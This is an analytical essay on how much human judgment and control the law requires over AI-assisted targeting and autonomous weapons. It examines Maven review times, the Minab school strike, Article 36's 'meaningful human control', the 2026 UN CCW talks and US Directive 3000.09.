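Several people may judge targets at the same time, so each decision can take longer than the interval between strikes. A supermarket with thirty checkouts can serve a customer every ten seconds and still give each one five minutes. An interval of less than a minute and a half between strikes therefore does not show that someone had less than that to judge each target.

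Suppose N people review n targets over T seconds, and each target needs separate reviews by *a* people. If the reviewers do nothing else, the average time per review is

N × T / (*a* × n).

For 1,000 targets in 24 hours, this gives:

| Reviewers working in parallel | One review per target | Three reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 48 minutes |

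The Pentagon does not appear to have published the number of reviewers. Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only 20 people. Kahn and colleagues write that this team performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed over 2,000. But there is no evidence that the staff for the Iran strikes was equally small.

T is also uncertain, because people can review targets before a war starts. If they spent two weeks on the first day's list, each review could have taken 14 times as long as in the table. They may also have divided their time unevenly, which the average doesn't show. For example, they may have spent days on the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a few seconds on a radar site.

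Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He may be right, but the number of strikes alone is not enough evidence.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts differ somewhat. The United States had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the strike's planners never saw the note because the relevant computer systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives this account, based on reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

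Most public information about the Pentagon's investigation comes from press reports. Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven, according to a summary in the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. But in March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

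These explanations are compatible, because software can recommend a site from old data and a person can approve it after looking at the same data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people had selected the target in advance and reviewed it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The 86-second average therefore doesn't measure how long this review took. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old data would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

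More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to get newer images or search other sources. The fourth condition of the five-part test requires both time and information, and in Minab information seems to have been the larger problem.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reported that the head of its UK business has also argued that militaries decide how to use AI in targeting. Militaries do make that decision, but Palantir still influences what a reviewer sees, including whether the software warns that an image is ten years old. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described Palantir's new emphasis on protecting civilians.

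The Pentagon has mostly presented Maven's speed as an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By early July the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame for the school strike nor formally released the investigation's findings (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that month lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). A US official told CNN that Central Command had received the findings in April but that the failures went back years and needed further examination (CNN, carried by KEYT).

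The Pentagon had not released them by November 26, according to O'Connor, and does not appear to have done so by early December. Outsiders therefore cannot check who approved the strike or what that person saw, although the fifth condition would require that they can. Even David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US forces in the Middle East, could only say in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

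In an analysis published in November for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026, *Maven's dawn*) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced and saw no evidence that the technology had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of AI-assisted operations, because militaries then cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

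### Refusing without knowing the target

An approval step can exist without meeting the requirement of time and information, as was probably the case in Minab. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system makes the connections from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. A soldier who sees only what the software shows could easily approve a strike on a school. But if approval is really required, the strike cannot go ahead when the soldier refuses or does not respond.

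A soldier who objects to the order itself, such as an order to bomb protesters in the capital, can refuse without studying the target. In the airplane experiments, participants had to notice a wrong recommendation, and nobody ordered them to accept it or threatened to punish them for rejecting it. The results are therefore little evidence of whether soldiers would disobey an unlawful order.

Maven could make that kind of refusal less effective by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a commander needs. If targeting takes 2,000 people, a commander planning an unlawful attack must worry that many will refuse, stall or tell outsiders. If it takes 20, the commander may be able to personally choose them all. Each of the 20 could still withhold approval, but the commander would need far fewer willing replacements.

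## Meaningful human control

The group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what is missing when someone approves force without being able to judge it. It is named after the article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, that requires states to review whether new weapons are legal. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". That November the group cited his assurance in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, and called on states to explain what such control consists of.

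The memo gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without the button. But the gun would hit the same targets if an engineer wired the light directly to it, and the only thing lost would be the possibility that the person does not press the button.

In a background paper for a UN meeting in April 2016, Article 36 based the standard on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and pressing a button without understanding what is happening is not control in any substantive sense. The group concluded that some human control is necessary and that it has to reach a threshold, which it calls "meaningful."

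### Four elements and one required act

The 2016 paper breaks the standard into four elements. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) proposed nearly the same list for the same meeting. Heather Roff was then at Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes is Article 36's managing partner. The last column below adds whether each element requires someone to act at a given moment or only requires that something be true.

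| Element | What it involves | Act or condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | The weapon responds as expected, fails rarely and without causing harm, and makes sense to its users | Condition, mostly settled in design and testing |
| Accurate information | Users know the objective, what will trigger the weapon, what its force will do, and who and what is in the area | Condition that must hold when someone decides to attack |
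| Timely human judgment and action, and a potential for timely intervention | A person weighs the information and chooses to activate the weapon, and may need a way to stop it later | Activation is an act; the ability to intervene is a condition |
| Accountability | Commanders answer for attacks, and others answer for the technology and the information behind them | Condition before and after the attack |

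Activation is the only act on the list. The other items either make the decision to activate better informed or make someone accountable for it. Article 36 describes activation as the point that ties the information together and the likely starting point for any later investigation.

The potential for intervention is only a veto and does not require a second human act. Article 36 does not demand it for every weapon. The 2016 paper proposes that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for systems that operate for longer periods, because the information behind the original decision goes out of date.

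In a 2017 paper, Article 36 turns the elements into questions for officials who review new weapons. The questions about intervention cover how long the system might operate, how many times it might apply force, what it can report back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its instructions after activation. Article 36 acknowledges that these questions are unlikely to produce "a single hard boundary" between enough control and too little. The answers to some questions also affect others. A weapon that reacts to a broad range of objects might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one that reacts to a narrow range.

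The 2013 memo uses sensor-fused artillery shells, such as the German SMArt 155, to show why area and time matter so much. A commander decides which patch of ground the shell will search and fires it there. The shell then scans the patch for a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match, which could also be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander cannot choose among the objects in the patch, but can know what is there if the patch is small and the shell arrives soon.

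A simple model illustrates how quickly that knowledge fades. Suppose civilian vehicles turn up at random at a rate of λ per square kilometer per hour, and a weapon searches A square kilometers for T hours after the commander's last look. The expected number of arrivals that the commander has not seen is

λ × A × T.

If λ is 0.1, a search of 4 square kilometers for half an hour gives 0.2 expected arrivals, and the chance that none turns up is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. A search of 40 square kilometers for five hours gives 20 expected arrivals. The area and the time are each ten times larger, so the expected unseen traffic is a hundred times larger. The commander made the same kind of decision in both cases but knew far less in the second.

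Article 36 makes the same point without numbers, and adds that a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small area on land. In the model, the open sea would have a much lower λ. The group says that for equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control.

### What counts as one attack

Article 36's full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the number of decisions it requires depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends drones against forty military vehicles traveling in three convoys across a province. If each vehicle is a separate attack, someone must make forty decisions, and if each convoy is, three. If the whole operation is one attack, only the decision at the start is required, and no one has to be given a chance to refuse after that.

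Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but it does not specify how large a single attack can be. The advocacy group Article 36 accepts that one attack can involve several applications of force against several objects, but argues that it must have boundaries in space, time or concept for the law to work. If commanders made legal judgments only about a broad campaign, they could find it acceptable overall even though many of its strikes would be unlawful individually.

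The group, Article 36, derives these boundaries from the treaty's rules. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective, and destroying that objective must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The people who "plan or decide upon an attack" must check the objective and, in some cases, call off the attack. The group concludes from these rules that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person has made a new legal judgment and has some means of acting on it.

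Under this rule, a drone that had destroyed the first convoy could not attack the second on its own. The step between attacks would be almost a checkpoint, as long as everyone agreed where the first attack ended.

Article 36 concedes that such agreement is hard to reach. Treating a group of fighting vehicles as one objective seems reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander understands less about the situation, and neither existing law nor the four elements determine when that understanding becomes inadequate. Article 36 worries that armed forces will resolve the uncertainty in favor of their weapons. As weapons become able to operate for longer and over larger areas, armed forces could broaden the idea of "an attack" to cover them. Legal reviews would then assess each new weapon against a standard already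 loosened to accommodate earlier ones.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari identifies a narrower limit in the duty to verify targets. Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual target. The duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that has not yet found a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, Sari gives the example of a weapon sent to destroy mobile rocket launchers. A commander can know in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that an object the weapon's sensor later detects is a launcher.

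Sari's argument shows that verification must continue until the weapon has picked out its target. This seems to move the human decision toward the last moment, but it does not quite require one there, because whether a machine may carry out that last part of verification is a separate question. Sari's article examines how the duty is divided between operators and machines in two arrangements modeled on real systems. If software is allowed to tell the launcher from the van, the legal duty to verify could be met with no person present.

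Article 36's treatment of missile defenses confirms that its unit of control is larger than one engagement. In *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), the group accepts that crews can use systems such as Aegis, C-RAM and Iron Dome with meaningful human control. The users understand what will trigger the weapon and control where and for how long it operates. A ship's gun in automatic mode might destroy ten missiles after one activation and still satisfy the standard. This is sensible for a ship under fire, but it means that the standard, even as its inventors apply it, does not guarantee a human decision before each use of force.

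### Why campaigners want the standard and two bans

Article 36's legal argument is that the law of war imposes duties on human beings, so it does not depend on machines being inaccurate. When a weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armored vehicle spares a civilian car, it is carrying out a process that a commander took into account when judging whether the attack would be lawful, not following the law itself. If the commander could not foresee what the process would do, then nobody applied the law to the strike, and better sensors would not change that. Defenders who point to the possible accuracy of autonomous weapons would therefore also have to show that a commander's general confidence in a weapon can replace a judgment about a particular attack.

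Article 36 is a founding member of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, which argued at the UN talks in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that control depends on users having a working understanding of their systems (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). An officer who launches a weapon without being able to foresee what it will hit can say afterwards, perhaps truthfully, that they did not intend the result.

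The campaigners also want bans, because some weapons might not allow enough control however carefully anyone used them. Article 36's 2024 proposal would require users to understand the weapon, evaluate where they plan to use it, and limit the area and duration of its use. It would prohibit any system that cannot be used this way. A drone whose target recognition kept changing through machine learning might be prohibited because its user could not know what would trigger it, but Article 36 would have such cases judged individually under the general rule.

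In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly supports a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. The prohibition would mainly spell out an existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

The second ban that both organizations seek, on autonomous weapons that target people, would go beyond existing law. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object, a soldier can no longer be lawfully attacked once wounded or surrendering, and a sensor might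 easily miss that change. Article 36 also makes the moral objection that killing people as the output of a machine process is dehumanizing, and compares the proposal to the way anti-personnel mines are treated differently from anti-vehicle mines.

The only objects the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack are those that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the afternoon, and a weapon activated in the morning would not detect the change.

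The ICRC's paper is unusual in also looking beyond war. It warns that armed forces or police could use anti-personnel autonomous weapons for law enforcement, where international human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and that states and armed groups could modify or misuse them. A ban would have one advantage over a rule about control if a government wanted to use such weapons on its own people, because no operator would need the courage to refuse to use a weapon that was never built. The ban would still leave gaps, since a weapon designed to destroy vehicles could kill the protesters inside a bus, and a government might turn it into an anti-personnel weapon by giving it a new target profile.

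### Too vague or too strict

Many governments and experts support human control in general, but critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" suspect that they agree only because nobody has defined it. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, made this argument in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). Someone who thinks that launching a Harpy is meaningful control and someone who thinks it is a clear case of losing control can both sign a statement supporting the phrase, even though they would disagree as soon as they had to apply it.

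Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe two views of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some people regard it as a way to make sure that forces comply with the existing law of war. Others want it to be a new legal principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Any weapon that can be used lawfully under existing law would be acceptable to the first group, but under the new principle a weapon could be more accurate than any soldier and still be unlawful because a human had too little involvement in its use.

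Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a threshold so high that ordinary weapons would fail it. Forces have long fired weapons at targets they could not see, relying on a map, a radar return or someone else's report. They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, have enough information to know that the action is lawful, and be properly trained with weapons designed and tested for effective control. These requirements overlap heavily with Article 36's elements. The disagreement is mainly about whether a treaty should demand more control than the law already does, and less about what control involves.

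Crootof argues that requiring a human decision would work against the purpose of the law of war if that decision made civilian deaths more likely than an autonomous response would. In Crootof's view, states may therefore read "meaningful human control" as adding to the existing protections for civilians but not as overriding them.

The United States has declined to adopt the phrase "meaningful human control" at the UN and prefers its own, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 working paper it argued that the important question is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A guided missile that corrects its own course gives the pilot less direct control than an unguided bomb, but it is more likely to hit the pilot's intended target.

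Article 36 replies to the charge of vagueness that "meaningful" was never supposed to be precise. The word marks a question for states to answer. Changing the adjective would not help, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would all leave the same question open. The group prefers "meaningful" partly because it suggests a moral concern as well as a technical one.

This is a fair answer to critics who prefer another adjective, and the law of war already relies on words that officers must interpret, such as "excessive" and "feasible". But officers have binding rules, military manuals and some court decisions to help them interpret those words. Negotiations were supposed to settle what "meaningful" requires, and in 2016 it was reasonable to ask for patience. By the end of 2026, governments had spent three years writing down those requirements, and the result shows how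 much they were willing to accept.

### The UN text

The work took place under the CCW, whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts, the CCW GGE on LAWS, to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who gave them a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version begins with a reminder that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did.

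The drafts combined the rival terms in their central formula, which a Reuters report in March 2026, carried by ThePrint, quoted as "context appropriate human judgment and control". "Control" is the campaigners' term and "judgment" is the American one. "Context appropriate" allows the amount required to vary, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's mission-based rules would. The drawback is that two governments can disagree about what is appropriate for the same drone over the same town.

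The 2025 draft's limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements gave the formula most of its content. A limit on engagements can partly replace a checkpoint. If a commander authorizes two engagements, the weapon must stop after the second, even if a jammed radio prevents anyone from ordering it to stop. But the draft set no numbers, so a commander could authorize two hundred.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes an informal consultation in January 2026 at which some delegates asked to add language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit systems that did not allow meaningful human control or its context-appropriate equivalent.

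By July, paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgment and control and listed four specific measures under that requirement. The ICRC urged states to keep that detail. It also noted that the draft no longer contained the 2025 versions' restriction to objects that are military by nature, and that it did not ban targeting people. At the final session, Human Rights Watch named paragraph 36 among the key elements to keep and asked states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one.

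The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Sari's analysis in EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds that its definition of these systems, in paragraph 25, leaves important questions open. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript of a September 4 meeting, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A sentry gun with an optional automatic mode would therefore seem to be covered even while soldiers kept it in manual mode.

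In den Bosch also clarified when a human has chosen the target. The report refers to a "specific group of targets", which the experts took to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as one particular formation. If people specify only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This distinction helps classify weapons, but it does not forbid attacks on a category, so it does not require anyone to choose the individual objects.

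The adopted report requires control and human judgment and specifies how people are to exercise them, according to in den Bosch, who described it to a preparatory meeting the following week. The word order may matter. The ICRC had described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", whereas the Turkish delegation and in den Bosch both spoke in September of "control and human judgment". In the later order, "human" clearly describes the judgment but need not describe the control. A government could therefore argue that software limits are a form of control even if no person can exercise any.

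Turkey joined the consensus but read the text narrowly in a statement made a few hours before adoption. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It also said that paragraph 36(d) permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized beforehand. On that reading, approving the parameters may be the last decision a human is required to make. If the parameters are "any armored vehicle in this province until Friday", a single approval on Monday could cover every strike until then.

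The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records that Austria considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a treaty, though it regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and the last-minute changes that a few delegations had demanded. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. If each state does so, other states cannot tell from a promise of human control exactly when a person must act.

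Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress but was enough to begin negotiations. The treaty's Review Conference was to make that decision in November.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday, November 16, with Russia blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as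 an alternative to "protocol".

On Friday afternoon, negotiators tried a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop new rules "where appropriate". During the night the proposal became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

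States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks will continue until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. Because the talks proceed by consensus, either country can also prevent the instrument from becoming a treaty.

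The outcome weakens the argument that a treaty will soon supply the missing definition of meaningful human control, but it does not prove that the term is too vague to put into law. States removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" because some opposed restrictions, and a more precise phrase might have met even more resistance. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. In 2024, Article 36 had already called for negotiations that would be open to all states and that no single country could block. A treaty made that way could have a stricter definition, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

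### Applying the five-part test

Meaningful human control best meets the condition that someone must have the time and information to refuse the use of force. It requires the person who activates the weapon to understand what will trigger it, what its force will do and who is likely to be nearby. Under Article 36's standard, the Minab strike would be a failure of control because the people who reviewed and approved the target lacked current information about the site.

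The standard also requires a person to judge the attack and activate the weapon before force can begin. Whether it fixes in advance the stage at which force can be refused depends on what counts as an attack. If an attack is one engagement, or one convoy, a person must authorize each one and could refuse any that remain after the first. If an attack is a week-long operation, the standard requires a human decision only at the start. Article 36 argues for defining an attack more narrowly but accepts missile defenses that engage many objects after one activation. The UN text leaves the size of an attack to context.

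The elements do not identify who must act. Article 36 refers to users and commanders, and the treaty refers to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which may include many people. If a subordinate refused, a commander could activate the weapon personally, and the attack would be under just as much human control. The problem is worse in a network. Sari points out that the sensor that finds a target, the software that validates it and the weapon that strikes it may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon system. It would then be hard to identify beforehand the person whose refusal would prevent a strike.

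The standard also does not let outsiders verify the step. Article 36 wants accountability for commanders and for the institutions that build and maintain weapons, and the July draft of the UN text would have required the operation of these systems to be traceable. Either could produce useful records, but a military could keep them to itself, and the governments that buy the weapons also carry out the legal reviews that Article 36 hopes to strengthen.

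For someone worried about misuse at home, the standard's main limitation is its purpose. The UN report ties control and human judgment to the law of armed conflict, so the requirement might not cover a police operation or the suppression of a protest. Article 36 describes control as a means of achieving the commander's intent, so a commander who fully understands the weapon, knows exactly who is in a square and activates the weapon to kill them has all the control that the four elements require, even though the attack is illegal.

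## Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States has had its own standard since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version kept the central requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be "designed to allow" both "commanders and operators" to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "the use of force". The deadline for another update passed in early September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, but the 2023 wording still appears to be current.

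### The requirement, word by word

"Designed to allow" places a duty on the people who develop a weapon, much as a seat belt law for carmakers gives drivers the chance to wear one without requiring them to. The Department of Defense counts training, doctrine and tactics as part of the design, along with hardware. The military services must develop all three to let people exercise judgment, so a weapon could meet the standard partly through how people are taught to use it.

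The directive contains one duty to exercise judgment. It incorporates the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, and under one of them personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This principle applies to people as well as designs, but it also leaves "appropriate" undefined and does not tie the judgment to any particular stage.

"Commanders and operators" could mean that each of them must be able to exercise judgment, or only that they must be able to do so between them. On the second reading, a colonel could supply all the judgment while planning the mission, and the sergeant who launches the weapon would only have to press the button. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but it does not define a commander.

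"Judgment" is a weaker word than "control", because a person can use judgment in deciding to do something and still be unable to stop it once it has begun. The Congressional Research Service explains that the US phrase requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

The directive does require weapons to have clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate their functions. Another of the AI principles calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior, but it does not require a person to do this, so an automatic cutoff might be enough. The principle also would not help an operator who objected to an attack that was going as the commander intended.

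Finally, the American phrase refers to judgment over "the use of force" in general, which covers a single judgment about a month of strikes. Article 36, by contrast, asks for control over individual attacks, which at least raises the question of how large an attack can be.

### Why "appropriate" has no definition

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as intentionally vague because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates.

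In its 2018 working paper for the CCW, the United States argued that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. For example, a missile's software may have to choose the instant of detonation because no person could react quickly enough, but that doesn't justify letting software decide whether to fire the missile.

Horowitz gives a similar reason why the directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz already counts switching the Phalanx to automatic mode as an exercise of judgment, and requiring a human to approve every shot would rule that mode out. In May 2022, while the Pentagon was preparing the revision, Horowitz said that the directive's basic approach "remains sound" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

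In a statement quoted by NOTUS, the Pentagon places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the operator and the chain of command, not the software. But a commander who launches a drone on a six-hour search may have to answer for a strike in the fifth hour that they had no chance to stop.

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies to guide its use of autonomous weapons. But it called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns these weapons raise, and found that the directive did not radically change the 2012 policy.

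In *A Human Touch* (2014), the legal scholar Dan Saxon argued that autonomous technology would keep getting faster and that the military advantages of speed would eventually make the "appropriate levels" standard ineffective. The official explanation of the standard gives this worry some support. According to Just Security, the appropriate level of judgment depends partly on the time available to engage. If one side deploys faster weapons, the other has less time to respond, so a lower level of judgment may become appropriate for it. It may then deploy faster weapons of its own, with the same effect on its opponent. The amount of judgment the standard requires could therefore fall without any change to its wording.

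The case for flexibility is a strong argument against requiring the same level of judgment for every weapon, but a weaker one for leaving every level unstated. Speed limits vary from road to road, but drivers can find out what each one is. The Pentagon could similarly specify that a ship's gun needs one human decision to turn on its automatic mode, while a drone over a town needs one for each target. It might want to keep these levels from enemies, but it could still share them with Congress. Without a stated level, the officials who want to use a weapon may also be the ones who decide how much judgment is appropriate for it.

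### What the definitions guarantee

The directive's definitions are more specific than its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment." They identify what a human must have done before each type of weapon can attack, but they do not set a level of judgment.

| US category | What puts a weapon in it | Last human act guaranteed | If the operator does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Activation | It can attack targets it selects |
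| Operator-supervised autonomous | It is autonomous, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement | Activation | It can attack targets it selects |
| Semi-autonomous | It is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Selection of the target or group | It can attack only what the operator selected |

The words "once activated" in the definition of an autonomous weapon mean that the definition does not depend on any human act after activation. The word "further" implies that an operator has intervened at least once, although the directive does not define activation or specify how soon before an attack it must happen. A crew might turn on a base's automatic defenses on Monday, and the guns could fire on Thursday without anyone having made another decision.

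A semi-autonomous weapon requires a later and more specific act, in which an operator selects what it will attack. The weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, and control when it fires. The definition does not distinguish an operator who studies an area and picks a target from one who accepts the only target the software suggests.

Software that suggests targets may not fall under the directive, which does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If an unarmed drone finds a truck, planning software recommends attacking it, and an operator selects it for a missile, the missile is semi-autonomous. But the directive may not cover the drone or the software, though both influenced the operator's choice. Just Security raises a similar concern about "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for using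 AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear where such systems fit into the Pentagon's categories.

The directive also defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, but as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with software that can choose targets could therefore still be semi-autonomous because of how a unit plans to use it. The directive limits this overlap by requiring senior review for most weapons with an autonomous mode, even if they also have a semi-autonomous one.

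A semi-autonomous weapon might become autonomous when it loses communications. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost its link would not start selecting new targets by itself. The 2023 version no longer states this rule. The omission may matter little in practice, because a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would still not fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. But readers now have to infer the rule.

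### The tanks that scattered

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a whole group of targets at once, so the guarantee of a human choice depends on what counts as a group. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify.

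A hypothetical case from Just Security tests this definition. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that someone has selected, so the swarm seems semi-autonomous at launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have separated.

One could argue that the operator selected the formation as a unit, so the target no longer exists once the tanks separate, and the drones need a new human decision before they attack anything. One could also argue that the operator selected the ten tanks themselves, so they remain selected after they separate. The second interpretation seems reasonable if the drones can tell which tanks those are, for example by using positions from a reconnaissance aircraft that has followed each one continuously.

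The difficulty arises when nobody has kept track. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, each able to drive at 20 kilometers per hour across country. After t hours, they could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (20t)² square kilometers.

Suppose the region also has one other enemy tank per 50 square kilometers, and a drone is equally likely to find any tank in the circle.

| Time since anyone saw the formation | Area the tanks could be in | Other tanks expected there | Approximate chance that the first tank found was in the formation |
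|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 km² | 0.7 | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 314 km² | 6.3 | 61% |

Tripling the time makes the area nine times as large. After half an hour, about two in five of the tanks the drones might find would be ones nobody had selected.

The directive does not set a minimum for this probability. It comes closest when it classifies fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets. For a brigade that has lost track of the tanks, the highest achievable probability could be 61%.

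Drones sent to attack "any enemy tank in this area" would be operating as autonomous weapons, because the phrase describes a type of target within a boundary, not a specific target group. The commander might reply that every enemy tank in the area is a lawful target, so it makes no difference which ones the drones find. In open country that may often be true, but the lack of a human choice could matter for a particular tank. Its crew may be climbing out to surrender, or it may have stopped beside a clinic, and nobody would have looked at it before the attack.

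This affects what the brigade may do, because the directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If officials approved the drones only as semi-autonomous weapons, then under Pentagon policy the brigade could not lawfully ignore the change just because it happened during the flight. The drones could send back images so an operator could select the tanks again, but jamming might prevent this.

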